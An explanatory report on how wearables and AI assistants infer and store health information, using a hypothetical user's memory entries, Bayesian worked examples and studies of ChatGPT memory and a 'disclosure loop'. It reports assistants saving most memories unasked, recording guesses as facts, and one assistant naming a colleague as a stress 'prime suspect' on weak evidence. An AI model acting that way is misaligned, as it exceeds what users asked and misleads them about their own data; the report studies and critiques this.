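How comfortable people are sharing their data depends heavily on who receives it, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict. Gabriele and Chiasson asked about 14 types of data and six groups of recipients, and found that people were more comfortable sharing with friends and work colleagues. In this and earlier research, users worried about insurers and advertisers, and about employers, who, unlike colleagues, decide on promotions.

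The type of data also matters. Participants were less willing to share graphs, such as their weight over time, than totals, such as the number of floors they had ever climbed. Location is a particular concern, more for some people than others. Jo, Jameel and colleagues asked 322 people how gender, race, age and LGBTQ identity affect their comfort with sharing fitness data in *I’m not as afraid as a woman might be*. The title quotes a participant talking about sharing an exact location, which is the most sensitive part of Ana's entry (e).

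People can be more willing to share their data for certain purposes. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data*, a systematic review, includes an Australian survey in which 77% of 101 adults said they would share data from their apps for health research. Most of them were women and most were under 26, so the exact figure may not hold for other groups. The finding also doesn't show whether people would share the same data with an app developer for marketing.

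Studies differ on whom people are reluctant to share their data with. Gabriele and Chiasson describe a 2012 study in which people who wore a Fitbit for a week shared some information less readily with family and friends than with strangers, whereas another team found that sharing with the general public was a major concern. Both attitudes are understandable, since a stranger may do more harm with a home address, but only someone who knows the wearer would ask why they were awake at 3 a.m.

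Schneegass and colleagues surveyed 249 people and found them more willing to share specific derived data, such as steps, than raw sensor readings. That preference is prudent because people can infer many other things from raw readings. In Ana's entry (d), though, the derived data is riskier to share, because most people could do little with a column of skin temperatures but anyone can understand "may be pregnant". Asking users whether they will share "derived data" is therefore of little use unless they are told what was derived. Velykoivanenko and colleagues add that non-experts in the same survey could not tell raw and derived data apart.

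What people agree to share can also differ from what they actually share. Zufferey and colleagues surveyed 628 American owners of Apple, Fitbit and Garmin devices who had connected another app. About half underestimated how many apps had access, and 63% were still sharing data with at least one app they no longer used. Two-thirds wrongly believed that an app could not read data from before they connected it. If Ana made that mistake, she would think she was sharing only tonight's sleep data when she was sharing data from every night since she bought the ring. Surveys of willingness to share are useful evidence about norms, but some respondents misunderstand what they are agreeing to.

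### From a sensor to a score

A smart ring shines light into the finger and records how much comes back as the blood pulses. Other sensors record movement and skin temperature. From these signals, software estimates heart rate and infers when the wearer slept, mostly from her stillness and slower pulse. A sleep laboratory also records brain waves. The 5 hours and 50 minutes in entry (b) counts as measured because it came from a device, but the device measured light and motion and estimated the sleep from them.

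Manufacturers then combine several estimates into a daily score for "readiness", "recovery" or "energy". The manufacturer decides what the score consists of and how much each part counts, so there is nothing outside the formula to check it against. A thermometer can be checked against a second one, but no instrument can show that Ana's true readiness was 71 when the app displayed 62.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an app rates sleep, resting heart rate and temperature from 0 to 100 and weights them at 50%, 30% and 20%. After a short night, Ana gets 40 for sleep, 80 for heart rate and 90 for temperature. The score is

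0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 62.

A week later she sleeps well but is coming down with a cold, and gets 90, 30 and 40. Her score is again 62. If the manufacturer switched to equal weights, the short night would score 70 and the cold 53, with no change in her body. An agent that remembers only "readiness 62" can't tell the short night from the cold, and it could mistake an update to the formula for a change in her health.

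Shaywitz gives the example of Julian Flieller, a runner whose tracker showed a heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats) of 60. The reading gave him "more stress than clarity". Heart rate variability is at least a defined quantity, but people still need help understanding what a value means for them.

### What can others infer from the signals?

Researchers have used data from wearables to detect many conditions and behaviors. Zufferey and colleagues list early signs of Parkinson's disease, sclerosis and COVID-19, as well as eating, drinking and smoking. Velykoivanenko and colleagues add alcohol intoxication and illegal drug use. These results show that the data contains information about these conditions and behaviors, but not how often an agent would be right about a particular person on a given day. An experiment may have a far higher share of cases than ordinary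 life does, and may compare clearly ill people with clearly healthy ones.

Liu and colleagues tested a task closer to an agent's daily work. They inserted artificial anomalies into recordings from 15 people, using 47 anomalies per model, and had the models write the statistical rules that decide when to wake the agent. The agent, which woke when a rule fired, correctly identified between 29% and 89% of the anomalies, depending on the model. These figures account for missed anomalies but not false alarms. Detecting an anomaly is also not enough for a diagnosis, since a raised heart rate shows that something has changed but does not identify the cause.

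Entry (c), Ana's low energy on Mondays, is closer to the summaries of fatigue and stress on which Liu and colleagues' models did poorly. This may be partly because the models were not good enough. But the signals probably also lack some of the information, because two people with the same pulse and the same hours of sleep can feel quite different.

Pregnancy has clearer physical signs. After ovulation, the hormone progesterone raises body temperature by a few tenths of a degree. The temperature usually falls again around the next period, but if the woman is pregnant, it stays up and her resting heart rate tends to rise too. A smart ring can detect this pattern, but a fever, several evenings of wine or a heat wave can also raise skin temperature and heart rate.

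Ana's thyroid condition or its treatment could also explain her ring data. Too high a dose of thyroid medicine can speed up the heart and warm the skin, and thyroid disorders can make periods irregular, which makes it harder to say when her temperature should have fallen. Her brief statement in entry (a) is therefore one of the best reasons to doubt entry (d). An agent that kept the ring data but not the record of her medicine would have less reason to be cautious.

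### How likely is it that Ana is pregnant?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It needs three numbers, and the values here are illustrative and do not describe any real ring. The prior, which is the probability of pregnancy before the signal, is 2%. The method flags 90% of pregnant women (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of women who are not pregnant (its specificity).

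Imagine 1,000 women like Ana. Twenty are pregnant, and the method flags 18 of them. Of the 980 who are not pregnant, it wrongly flags 5%, or 49. That makes 67 flagged women, of whom 18 are pregnant. As a formula:

P(pregnant | signal) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%.

A method that sounds at least 90% accurate is wrong about nearly three of every four women it flags, because far more women can set off a false alarm than a correct one. Being flagged still raises the probability from 2% to 27%, while not being flagged lowers it to about 0.2%.

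The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others:

| Prior | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability of pregnancy after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 95% | 27% |
| 2% | 100% | 95% | 29% |
| 2% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 95% | 3% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 82% |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would more than double the probability that a woman with this signal is pregnant, while catching every pregnancy would barely raise it. The most important factor is the prior, or how likely she was to be pregnant before the signal appeared. The same signal could be strong evidence for a woman who is trying to conceive but would mean almost nothing for one who rarely has sex with men. To make a more accurate guess about Ana, the agent would need more intimate data, including details of her sex life and contraception.

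Repeating the check does not solve the problem. If the agent checked once a month, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a woman who was not pregnant at any point in the year would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Two signals on consecutive nights are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a fever that caused the first probably caused the second.

The phrase "may be pregnant" is accurate at a probability of 27%, but it would also be accurate at 3% or 82%. If the agent records the phrase without the number, neither Ana nor another program can tell which was meant. A home test would show whether she is pregnant far more reliably than another month of ring data. Access to the entry should be limited even if it is unreliable, because a manager who read it might pass Ana over for a promotion before anyone found out it was false.

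### What does a language model add?

Many of Li and colleagues' participants wanted to see connections between different parts of their lives, but their tools mostly displayed one part at a time. Language models are good at finding these connections. Shaywitz describes people who now give an AI their workouts, sleep, calendars, emails and medical records. One runner built a dashboard that helps her connect a sluggish run with a bad night's sleep or the start of her period. Flieller used to get only his readings, and now he asks Claude to explain what they mean for his training.

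To find out what people want from a personal health agent, Heydari, Gu and colleagues collected 1,370 questions from Google Search, Gemini and Fitbit users, and 555 survey responses (*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, 2025). A model can calculate exact answers to some questions about personal data, such as a user's average resting heart rate on days with a sleep score above 86. Questions about causes, such as what bedtime would improve that score, require more than a record of bedtimes and scores, because the user may also drink or worry on the nights she goes to bed late.

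In a sample reply, a research prototype that Heydari and colleagues built at Google reported that a user's deep sleep made up 12.7% of the night, below a recommended 20–25%, that the user's readiness score averaged 48.9, and that the two were "likely related". They probably were, but readiness formulas commonly include sleep, so a bad night can lower the score by arithmetic alone. The connection sounds like a finding, but the user learns nothing new about their body from it.

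Software can check the numbers in such a reply. In Liu and colleagues' system, a verifier compares each figure with the result of the database query behind it. No comparable check exists for the explanation that connects the figures. Small errors also add up over a conversation. Gemini-3.5-flash got 98% of individual turns right but completed only 37% of five-turn sessions without a mistake, counting errors in how it assigned requests to its sub-agents. Newer models will make fewer of these errors, but they can still draw a plausible conclusion from too little evidence.

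Shaywitz also mentions an engineer in India who combined his calendar with his heart-rate data and asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". But any such comparison will rank someone highest, even if no colleague is causing stress. The engineer's heart rate may have been higher in that colleague's meetings because he had just drunk coffee or climbed the stairs. Claude also made an inference about the colleague's effect on someone else's body, though the colleague had never worn a sensor or agreed to anything.

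Entry (c) may have a similar origin. Suppose Ana's energy has no weekly pattern, and each day is equally likely to be the worst of its week. Over four weeks, there is still a 65% chance that some day of the week will be the worst at least twice. An agent looking for a pattern will therefore often find one, and "her energy is low on Mondays" is easy to believe because so many people dislike Mondays. If the agent then suggests lighter Mondays and Ana does less on them, her activity data may seem to confirm the entry.

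Nine non-technical volunteers who used Liu and colleagues' agent for two months appreciated its explanations and rated it between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5 on each of five aspects. Some said that its reports on sleep and recovery got them to look again at data they had been ignoring. The volunteers credited it mainly with being more proactive and personal than earlier tools, and less often with being more accurate. The group was small and self-selected, but the distinction is useful because a user can like an explanation without being able to tell whether it is true.

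Unlike a ring, the Google prototype can also ask the user questions. In its sample reply, it asked about bedtimes and routines, and whether the user woke up rested, before recommending anything. Ana's agent could ask her the same thing on a few Mondays.

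## What do assistants store about health today, and how do guesses become records?

Asking Ana about her Mondays would help only if her agent still treated her low energy as a guess. Once the guess is saved to memory, it may look no different from something she said. Outsiders can rarely check this because memories are stored in private accounts. The best evidence they have so far comes from ChatGPT users who downloaded their data and donated it to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users, nearly all in Europe and the United States. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations and 7,051 memory entries from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

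Both audits cover ChatGPT's older saved memories, not the background synthesis that became its main system in June 2026. ChatGPT wrote the older entries with an internal tool called "bio", whose updates appeared in users' data exports, so the researchers could match each entry to the message just before it. As far as Zaman and Hoque know, the current export no longer contains memory entries, and they found no comparable field in exports from Claude or Gemini. For now, the most detailed evidence about an assistant's memory comes from ChatGPT as it was until early 2026.

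### Who decides what to save?

Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget". They found a request in 84 cases (4%), so ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without a detected request. Zaman and Hoque ran a similar search in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, accepting near matches to allow for misspellings, and found requests for 4.6% of entries.

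A keyword search can misclassify requests. Someone who asks how to store insulin would count as making one, while someone who writes "keep in mind that I can't eat nuts" might not. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella instead had the language model GPT-5 label 12,112 memories and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of them. These memories appear to come from the same donations as Zaman and Hoque's, since both analyses found 766 users with at least one entry. Zaman and Hoque seem to have grouped memories by conversation, which would explain their lower total. The share of requested memories depends on the method, but by all three counts ChatGPT chose nearly all the entries itself.

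Based on OpenAI's account of the 2024 design, we would expect ChatGPT to save Ana's thyroid remark only if she asked. But ChatGPT saved most entries in the donated data without such a request, so it could well have saved her remark anyway.

Users may welcome an entry they didn't request. Ana might be glad not to have to explain her medicine twice, and neither audit collected users' opinions of their entries. But she can object to an entry only if she knows about it. When Zaman and Hoque tested ChatGPT themselves, it displayed a notice for some memory updates but not all.

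### How much of it concerns health?

Dash and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o the definitions in the EU's data protection law and had it label every entry. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data, which the law protects more strictly, in 7%. Health data was the most common special-category type, appearing in 61% of those entries, or about 4% of all entries (roughly 90).

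Even so, 35% of participants had health information stored. That percentage probably refers to the 65 people who had any entries, not to all 80, because Dash and colleagues also report personal data for 91% of participants, and only 81% of the 80 had any entries. On that reading, about 23 people had health information in memory. Such a small share of entries can affect this many people because the 65 users had about 32 entries each, and one entry about an illness is enough for a user to be counted.

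The labels are approximate. When two of the researchers labeled 100 entries by hand, their labels matched each other's 88% of the time and the model's 74%. Because special-category data is uncommon, errors at that rate could change the 7% figure considerably.

Zaman and Hoque report a far higher figure. They used an open model, Llama 3.3, which classed 2,899 of the 7,051 entries, or 41%, as health-related. Their definition was much broader, so this does not necessarily mean that users in these four countries had ten times as much health information in memory. Of the 2,899 entries, 62% fall into a category for age, gender or occupation. Such details are supposed to count only when they give context to a medical question, but one of the published examples describes a 74-year-old grandfather who looks after a toddler in a house with steep stairs. Another 17% concern diet, exercise, sleep and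 similar habits.

Symptoms and stigmatized conditions are the categories closest to what people usually mean by health information. Zaman and Hoque define stigmatized conditions as mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use. Together the two categories account for 260 entries, or 3.7% of the total. This is close to the 4% in Dash and colleagues' data, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

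Zaman and Hoque's own risk scores suggest that the 41% figure is too high. Llama scored each entry from 1 to 5, where 1 (no risk) means that the entry is entirely general or contains no personal health data. It gave 5,760 entries a 1 and only 1,291 a higher score, so at least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health-related" entries must have scored 1. The 18% of entries that scored above 1 would be a more defensible headline figure, though even that includes harmless remarks about exercise.

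Which of Ana's entries count as health information depends on the audit's definition. Her thyroid medicine and possible pregnancy would count in either audit. Her run at 6:30 would probably count only in Zaman and Hoque's, as an exercise habit. They also instructed Llama to assume that a symptom is the user's own unless the user says otherwise, so Ana's question about chest pain would count as information about her own health even if she was asking about her father.

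Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The most sensitive were 23 memories that GPT-5 classed as medical records. One listed six drugs, most with their doses, and others described fertility treatment. More than a quarter of users had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a coworker. If ChatGPT saved something about Ana's father, he would have no way of finding out.

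OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about whether ChatGPT should remember health details unasked. *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember them unless the user explicitly asks. The main page on memory says only that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, which fits Dash and colleagues' donated data better. ChatGPT almost certainly saved many of the 90 or so health entries in that data without being asked. Users requested only 84 entries on all topics, and it is very unlikely that nearly all of those were about health.

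### Does memory favor the riskiest facts?

Zaman and Hoque rated 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries as a high or extreme privacy risk. These nearly equal rates give little support to their stronger claim that ChatGPT's memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits", which would make memory worse for privacy than a random sample of the user's chats.

The results are more mixed when broken down by category. The first two columns of figures below show each category's share of the health-related material. The last two, calculated from the same counts, show its share of all the material.

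| Category | Health-related chats | Health-related entries | All chats | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation | 40% | 62% | 8.4% | 25.6% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep and similar habits | 25% | 17% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Symptoms | 16% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Stigmatized conditions | 8.1% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Names of hospitals or doctors | 8.6% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Direct identifiers, such as a patient number | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

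Symptoms and stigmatized conditions make up a smaller share of the health-related material in memory than in chats, partly because age and occupation take up so much of it in memory. As a share of all material, health-related or not, stigmatized conditions are about as common in memory as in chats, symptoms are about half as common, and direct identifiers are more than twice as common. Only 68 entries contain direct identifiers, so a few dozen labeling errors could change the last result.

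A better test would compare the share of high-risk conversations from which ChatGPT saved something risky with the share for other conversations. Zaman and Hoque have the data to do this, since every entry includes its conversation's identifier.

A better reason to worry about memory is that it is a short list of facts about one person, whereas the user's chats are long and full of recipes and homework. This concern applies even if memory doesn't favor risky facts. Garimella points out that anyone who wanted a quick picture of someone's life would choose the memory. He had a model estimate how easily someone could identify each of 577 users, all with at least three memories, from their full list. The model rated 83% of them as medium risk and 2.3% as high risk.

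### Can users keep themselves out of memory?

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield. Before a user sends a message, it predicts the memory entry ChatGPT would make from it, warns the user if that entry would be sensitive, and suggests a wording that asks the same thing without attributing it to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

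The tool uses open models, which the researchers either fine-tuned on about 87 examples or prompted with ten. Two of the researchers compared the tool's predictions with the real entries and rated them highly similar in 78% of cases for the fine-tuned models and 84% for the prompted ones.

They tested the rewordings on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that all of the prompted models' rewordings and 94% of the fine-tuned models' were less tied to the user than the originals. The researchers found that the answers stayed useful in 91% of cases for the prompted models and 87% for the fine-tuned ones. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers didn't check whether ChatGPT would still save an entry from the reworded message.

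Rewording suits some questions better than others. Ana could ask which breakfasts suit people who take thyroid medicine and get an equally useful answer. One participant described constant hunger, frequent urination and a high A1C (a measure of blood sugar), and wanted to know whether she might have diabetes. A useful answer depends on those details, so the tool could remove little more than the "I". Successful rewording also keeps the agent from learning facts it could use later. If Ana's agent never learns that she takes the medicine, it can't leave a gap between the pill and the coffee when it plans her morning.

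### From a remark to a trait

Dash and colleagues also checked whether the entries matched what users had said, and described 84% as directly grounded in users' own words. They measured this by counting how many of an entry's words appear anywhere in the user's history, which is a weak test. If Ana said "my mother takes thyroid medicine", the unsupported entry "Ana takes thyroid medicine" would still share most of its words with her statement. The history also included earlier memories, so an entry could score well by repeating an older one.

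GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as things users had said outright or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to, but others were guesses. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day, and ChatGPT saved that he wants to improve his energy levels by changing his diet.

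Neither guess is unreasonable, but each turns a request made on one occasion into a general statement about a person. Zaman and Hoque give medical examples, which a model rewrote with invented details to protect the users. One is an undated entry that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and has a slight fever in the evenings. In a later session, the assistant could treat the cough as a chronic condition. The examples show passing symptoms stored as lasting traits, but not how often this happens.

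Other memory software has the same weakness. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found in constructed tests that two products rewrote tentative remarks as facts and kept outdated remarks when they received no correction.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that people may accept what a system has seen about them but not what it has concluded. It therefore recommends that an interface keep the two apart and let users trace each back to the original messages. This is good advice, but it becomes hard to follow once an agent uses its conclusions in conversation, because the user's reply can make a conclusion look like a fact.

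### The disclosure loop

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) calls this process a loop. The agent takes something it remembers as given, the user confirms it or doesn't correct it, and the agent records it again.

Ana's entry (c) could go through the loop like this. The agent has concluded from a few weeks of data that her energy is low on Mondays. When she asks for help planning her week, it proposes a schedule and mentions that it has kept Monday light. Ana thanks it and asks to move the dentist to Thursday. She has said nothing about her energy, but the session summary records that she prefers light Mondays because she is tired. A month later, the agent has several entries that agree, all based on the same guess. If she had replied that Mondays had been hard since she started the new medicine, the agent would also have learned that she was taking one.

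Kaneko and colleagues did not include energy among the attributes they studied, so the example is only an analogy. They simulated users, which let them give the same person an agent with memory and an agent without. They built 300 users from individual responses to a US census survey. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each user through 80 sessions, making one everyday request in each. Four models served as the agent: the open models DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra.

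In both versions, the agent's model added a summary to a record after every session. The versions differed only in whether the agent could read the record while talking to the user. After every fifth session, the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Kaneko and colleagues then calculated the share it got right, giving less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. They call this share "empirical leakage". It measures what someone who obtained the record could work out, although nothing in the experiment reached an outsider.

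### How much does memory add?

By the last session, the models could infer 56% to 65% of the attributes if the agent had used its memory and 50% to 57% if it had not, an average difference of 6 percentage points. Most of what the record reveals therefore comes simply from keeping summaries of 80 conversations, and some of the guesses are easy because several attributes have only two possible values. But the difference generally grew with the number of sessions, and people may use a real agent for years. It was also somewhat larger when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Kimi K3, read the same records.

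Users disclosed the extra information themselves. In their opening messages, they disclosed attributes about equally often whether or not the agent had memory. In later turns, after the agent had replied, 18.5% of users' messages contained the exact value of an attribute when the agent had memory, compared with 12.1% when it did not.

More than a third of the replies from agents with memory mentioned information that came only from an earlier session. Users confirmed these and similar mentions 28% of the time, corrected them 5% of the time, and carried on without doing either 66% of the time. Most people would also carry on if a friend suggested a restaurant "since you're off on Fridays", rather than stop to explain their working hours. The summaries sometimes recorded these unchallenged assumptions as facts about the user, even though Kaneko and colleagues had told the models to record only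 what the user said.

The researchers tested whether each pass through the loop makes the next more likely by editing the agents' replies in sessions 41 to 50. They removed every mention of some attributes and left others alone. Users disclosed an exact value for the first time for 58 of every 1,000 attributes left alone, compared with 37 of every 1,000 edited out. If each mention affected only the user's next message, the difference would have been about 9 rather than 21, so the mentions must also have led to further mentions and disclosures later.

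### Can the user get out of the loop?

About 3% of the agents' replies carried forward a wrong value. Users corrected 31% of these errors, and the model guessed the same wrong value again at the next check in 33% of cases. Ana could also delete a wrong entry through her agent's memory controls, but only if she noticed it there.

Users give up some privacy when they correct an error, because the correction discloses information about them. In another version of the experiment, Kaneko and colleagues told users not to state or confirm any of their attributes and blocked messages that did so. These users corrected only 3% of the errors, and the model repeated 52% of them at the next check.

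Refusing to answer did not solve the problem, because people with something to hide refuse more often. When the agent mentioned disability, simulated users with a disability declined to discuss it 18% of the time, and users without one 6% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 users have a disability. Then 18 of those 100 decline, and so do 54 of the other 900. The probability that someone who declines has a disability is

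18 / (18 + 54) = 25%,

compared with 10% before. A refusal is real evidence, but an agent that treated it as a "yes" would be wrong three times out of four.

The models' guesses shifted in that direction. After a refusal, they correctly identified 38% of users with a disability, up from 29%, and 74% of users without one, down from 86%. The effect was larger for health insurance. A refusal tended either to reveal a sensitive fact or to lead the models to infer a false one. If Ana told her agent that she would rather not discuss pregnancy, it might become more confident in entry (d), whether or not she is pregnant.

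These results are associations, because the simulated users chose when to refuse, and their sense of what is sensitive came from Claude. When users were free to respond however they liked, only about 1% of their reactions were refusals.

### Do real people behave this way?

In a pilot by Kaneko and colleagues, eight people each discussed their own lives with an agent based on DeepSeek V4-Flash over 30 sessions. The agent's access to memory switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers asked participants not to directly state any of eight non-health attributes, including their age, occupation and marital status.

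By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. Seven of the participants did not remember stating at least one of the attributes it got right. Across the group, the model first got an attribute right 31 times in a session with memory and 7 times in a session without it, and every participant had more of these first correct inferences in sessions with memory.

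Participants let 80% of the agent's mentions pass, whether or not it had memory, but the agent made about four times as many mentions with memory (214) as without it (54). In sessions with memory, participants confirmed 11% of the mentions, although they had agreed not to state the attributes. Simulated users under a similar restriction confirmed 2%, so the simulation may understate how readily people confirm what an agent assumes. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the pilot is good evidence that the loop isn't unique to Claude. It could not show whether errors persist in the same way, because the researchers did not record the participants' true attributes.

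### Changing what the agent says

The most effective remedy was a short addition to the agent's instructions. Under the added rule, the agent may still use what the user asked for, tried or preferred in earlier sessions, but it must not state or presuppose any of the 24 attributes, or ask the user to confirm one, unless the user raises that attribute in the current conversation.

Kaneko and colleagues compared this with software that anonymizes either the user's messages or the summaries before they enter the record. The figures below are averages for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. A judge model rated helpfulness and consistency with earlier sessions from 1 to 5.

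| Setting | Replies that mention an attribute | Attributes inferred | Consistency | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31% | 53% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Memory | 54% | 58% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Memory, user's messages anonymized | 35% | 49% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Memory, summaries anonymized | 39% | 51% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Memory, added instruction | 12% | 53% | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Anonymizing hides more, but it removes much of what makes memory useful. The instruction keeps most of the benefit and lowers the share of inferred attributes to what it is without memory. That share is unlikely to fall much further, because the summaries still accumulate.

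The instruction also worked when the researchers replaced the growing record with Mem0, a product that updates and deletes individual facts, and with a system that retrieved only the five most relevant summaries. Even without the instruction, retrieval narrowed the gap between memory and no memory, presumably because the agent had fewer old details to bring up. The instruction mostly worked when stronger models read the record, with the exception of Kimi K3. It inferred 58% of the attributes from Qwen's records, compared with 62% without the instruction and 53% without memory.

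The list includes disability and health insurance but not energy, sleep, pregnancy or medication, so a provider would have to extend it for Ana. An agent with the longer list would not tell her that it had kept Monday light, but it could ask an open question, such as how she wants to spread the work over the week. Her thyroid medicine needs an exception, because an agent that waited for her to mention it could recommend a supplement that interferes with it. It would be reasonable to let the agent bring up something she has stated herself when silence could harm her, and to keep its own guesses out of the conversation unless it clearly presents them as guesses.

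## Which inferences should an agent keep, and for how long?

An instruction can stop an agent from mentioning its guesses, but the guesses stay in memory, where a later model, an add-on or a thief may read them. *What should AI forget?* (2026) examines what an AI should not remember in the first place. It rejects simply telling users to share less, because people often disclose something sensitive on purpose so that the assistant can use it. Ana mentioned her thyroid medicine to get breakfast ideas. She wanted the agent to use the fact that evening, but that doesn't mean she wanted it kept for years. Current memory controls only partly let users make that distinction.

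### Keep much, because forgetting can harm

Developers of personal health agents argue that good advice depends on knowing a user's history. Christakis, summarizing research on such agents, writes that guidance that ignores a person's medicines, allergies or existing conditions may do harm. For example, calcium and iron tablets can keep the body from absorbing thyroid hormone, and Ana may not think to mention her thyroid medicine when she asks about supplements. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Christakis, 68% of physicians were comfortable with patients asking AI about medication, although nearly half opposed its use for interpreting pathology results.

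The argument is strongest for a short list of lasting facts, most of which the user can state herself. It is weaker for guesses, since a false entry can do as much harm as a missing one. An agent that wrongly believes Ana is pregnant might steer her away from a painkiller she could safely take. The problems with keeping everything also grow over time. *FSFM* (2026), which proposes a method of selective forgetting for agents, lists rising storage needs and greater exposure to attackers, who can steal old private data or plant harmful content that stays in memory indefinitely.

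### Keep only what the user said

A stricter rule is to save only what the user has stated or confirmed. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory of their work with a user, comes close to this. Under its instructions, a model sorts possible memories into six types, such as lasting facts about the user, and saves nothing if it would have to guess. The model must never save the assistant's speculation or treat the premise of a question as a fact, so "is my shoe broken?" does not produce a memory of a broken shoe. By the same rule, Ana's question about chest pain would not produce a memory of chest pain.

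This would prevent the disclosure loop, as long as the agent counts only a clear yes, not silence, as confirmation. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users let about two-thirds of their agent's assumptions pass without comment.

But the rule depends only on where an entry came from. Ana never said how long she sleeps on average, so the agent would have to ask her to confirm a number she can't check from memory. She did say that she runs alone at 6:30, so the agent would keep that entry despite the danger.

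### Keep the readings and recompute

An agent can also work out conclusions from the raw data when a question calls for them, instead of storing them. Heydari and colleagues built this ability into their prototype at Google. One of its sub-agents answers questions such as how many hours the user slept on average last month. It plans a statistical analysis, writes the code and runs it on the user's data. The answer is as current as the data, whereas a stored average goes out of date.

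Heydari and colleagues do not present recomputing as a privacy measure, and their prototype also keeps a memory. Recomputing has a serious privacy drawback because someone has to keep the readings. Any program that can read the temperatures and heart rates behind "may be pregnant" can draw the same conclusion again in seconds. It helps if the readings stay in the health store on Ana's phone and the agent reads them only when it needs them, because the agent's provider then holds no permanent second copy.

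An agent that deletes its inferences also loses the record of which ones were wrong, so it may repeat them. Suppose a pattern in Ana's temperature readings leads her agent to ask in April whether she might be pregnant, and she takes a test and says no. If the agent keeps no record of this, a similar pattern in May could lead it to ask again. It could store "not pregnant in April," but that is almost as intimate as the original guess. A preference such as "don't comment on temperature patterns" would prevent the question just as well and reveal much less.

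### Sealed mode

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, proposes a clearly labeled "sealed mode" with six protections for sensitive conversations, starting with health. The company would not train models on sealed conversations. It would not show advertising in them or use them to choose advertising elsewhere. Personalization would stay inside the mode. The company would delete conversations quickly by default, apart from short-lived security logs. Employees could read them only in exceptional cases, under set criteria and with a record of the access. Encryption and protected hardware would limit what staff are able to read, so that users do not have to rely on a promise alone.

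In sealed mode, the agent can still remember health information. With the user's explicit permission, it would keep a "Health Profile" of, for example, her age range, conditions, medicines and allergies, which she could view and delete at any time. A temporary chat, which several assistants already offer, doesn't carry this information over to later conversations. In sealed mode, the agent could draw on Ana's medicine for every health question, and the medicine would never come up in other conversations.

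Christakis expects the objection that people would use the mode to hide abuse. He would limit it to health topics and allow narrow automated checks, such as for threats of imminent self-harm. He argues that the technology is ready because Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing already run consumer AI on protected hardware. He leaves open who should verify a provider's claims. Companies could vouch for themselves quickly, but outsiders would struggle to check what they say. Certification by regulators would be more credible but might not keep up with the products.

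Christakis later compared the five health products of early 2026 with these components, and none had them all. Every company encrypted health data, but he found none that had made itself unable to read it. Four of the five described limits on staff access vaguely or not at all. He connects this with a copyright case in which a court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of chat logs. A company couldn't produce readable conversations under such an order if it had no way to read them.

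The main difficulty is deciding what goes into the sealed mode, since people mention their health while discussing other things, as Ana did when she asked about breakfast. If the profile stays in the mode, the agent that plans her morning can't schedule a gap between the pill and the coffee. The mode would have to release something like "no coffee before 7:30", so it would no longer be fully sealed. It also wouldn't cover her run, which isn't a health conversation. The examples given for the profile are all facts a user could state, so it is unclear whether a guess belongs there.

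### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data companies collect but very little over what companies infer from it. They propose a right that would require a company to justify a "high-risk" inference before using it at scale. The company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards, though the company would not have to change it.

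An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Entry (d) qualifies because it invades privacy. The provider would have to justify searching sleep data for signs of pregnancy and show how reliable the method is. A method that is wrong about most of the women it flags would be hard to defend. Entry (c), Ana's low energy on Mondays, is hard to verify, but no such decision depends on it unless her manager sees it. The right would probably not cover it while it stays with her agent.

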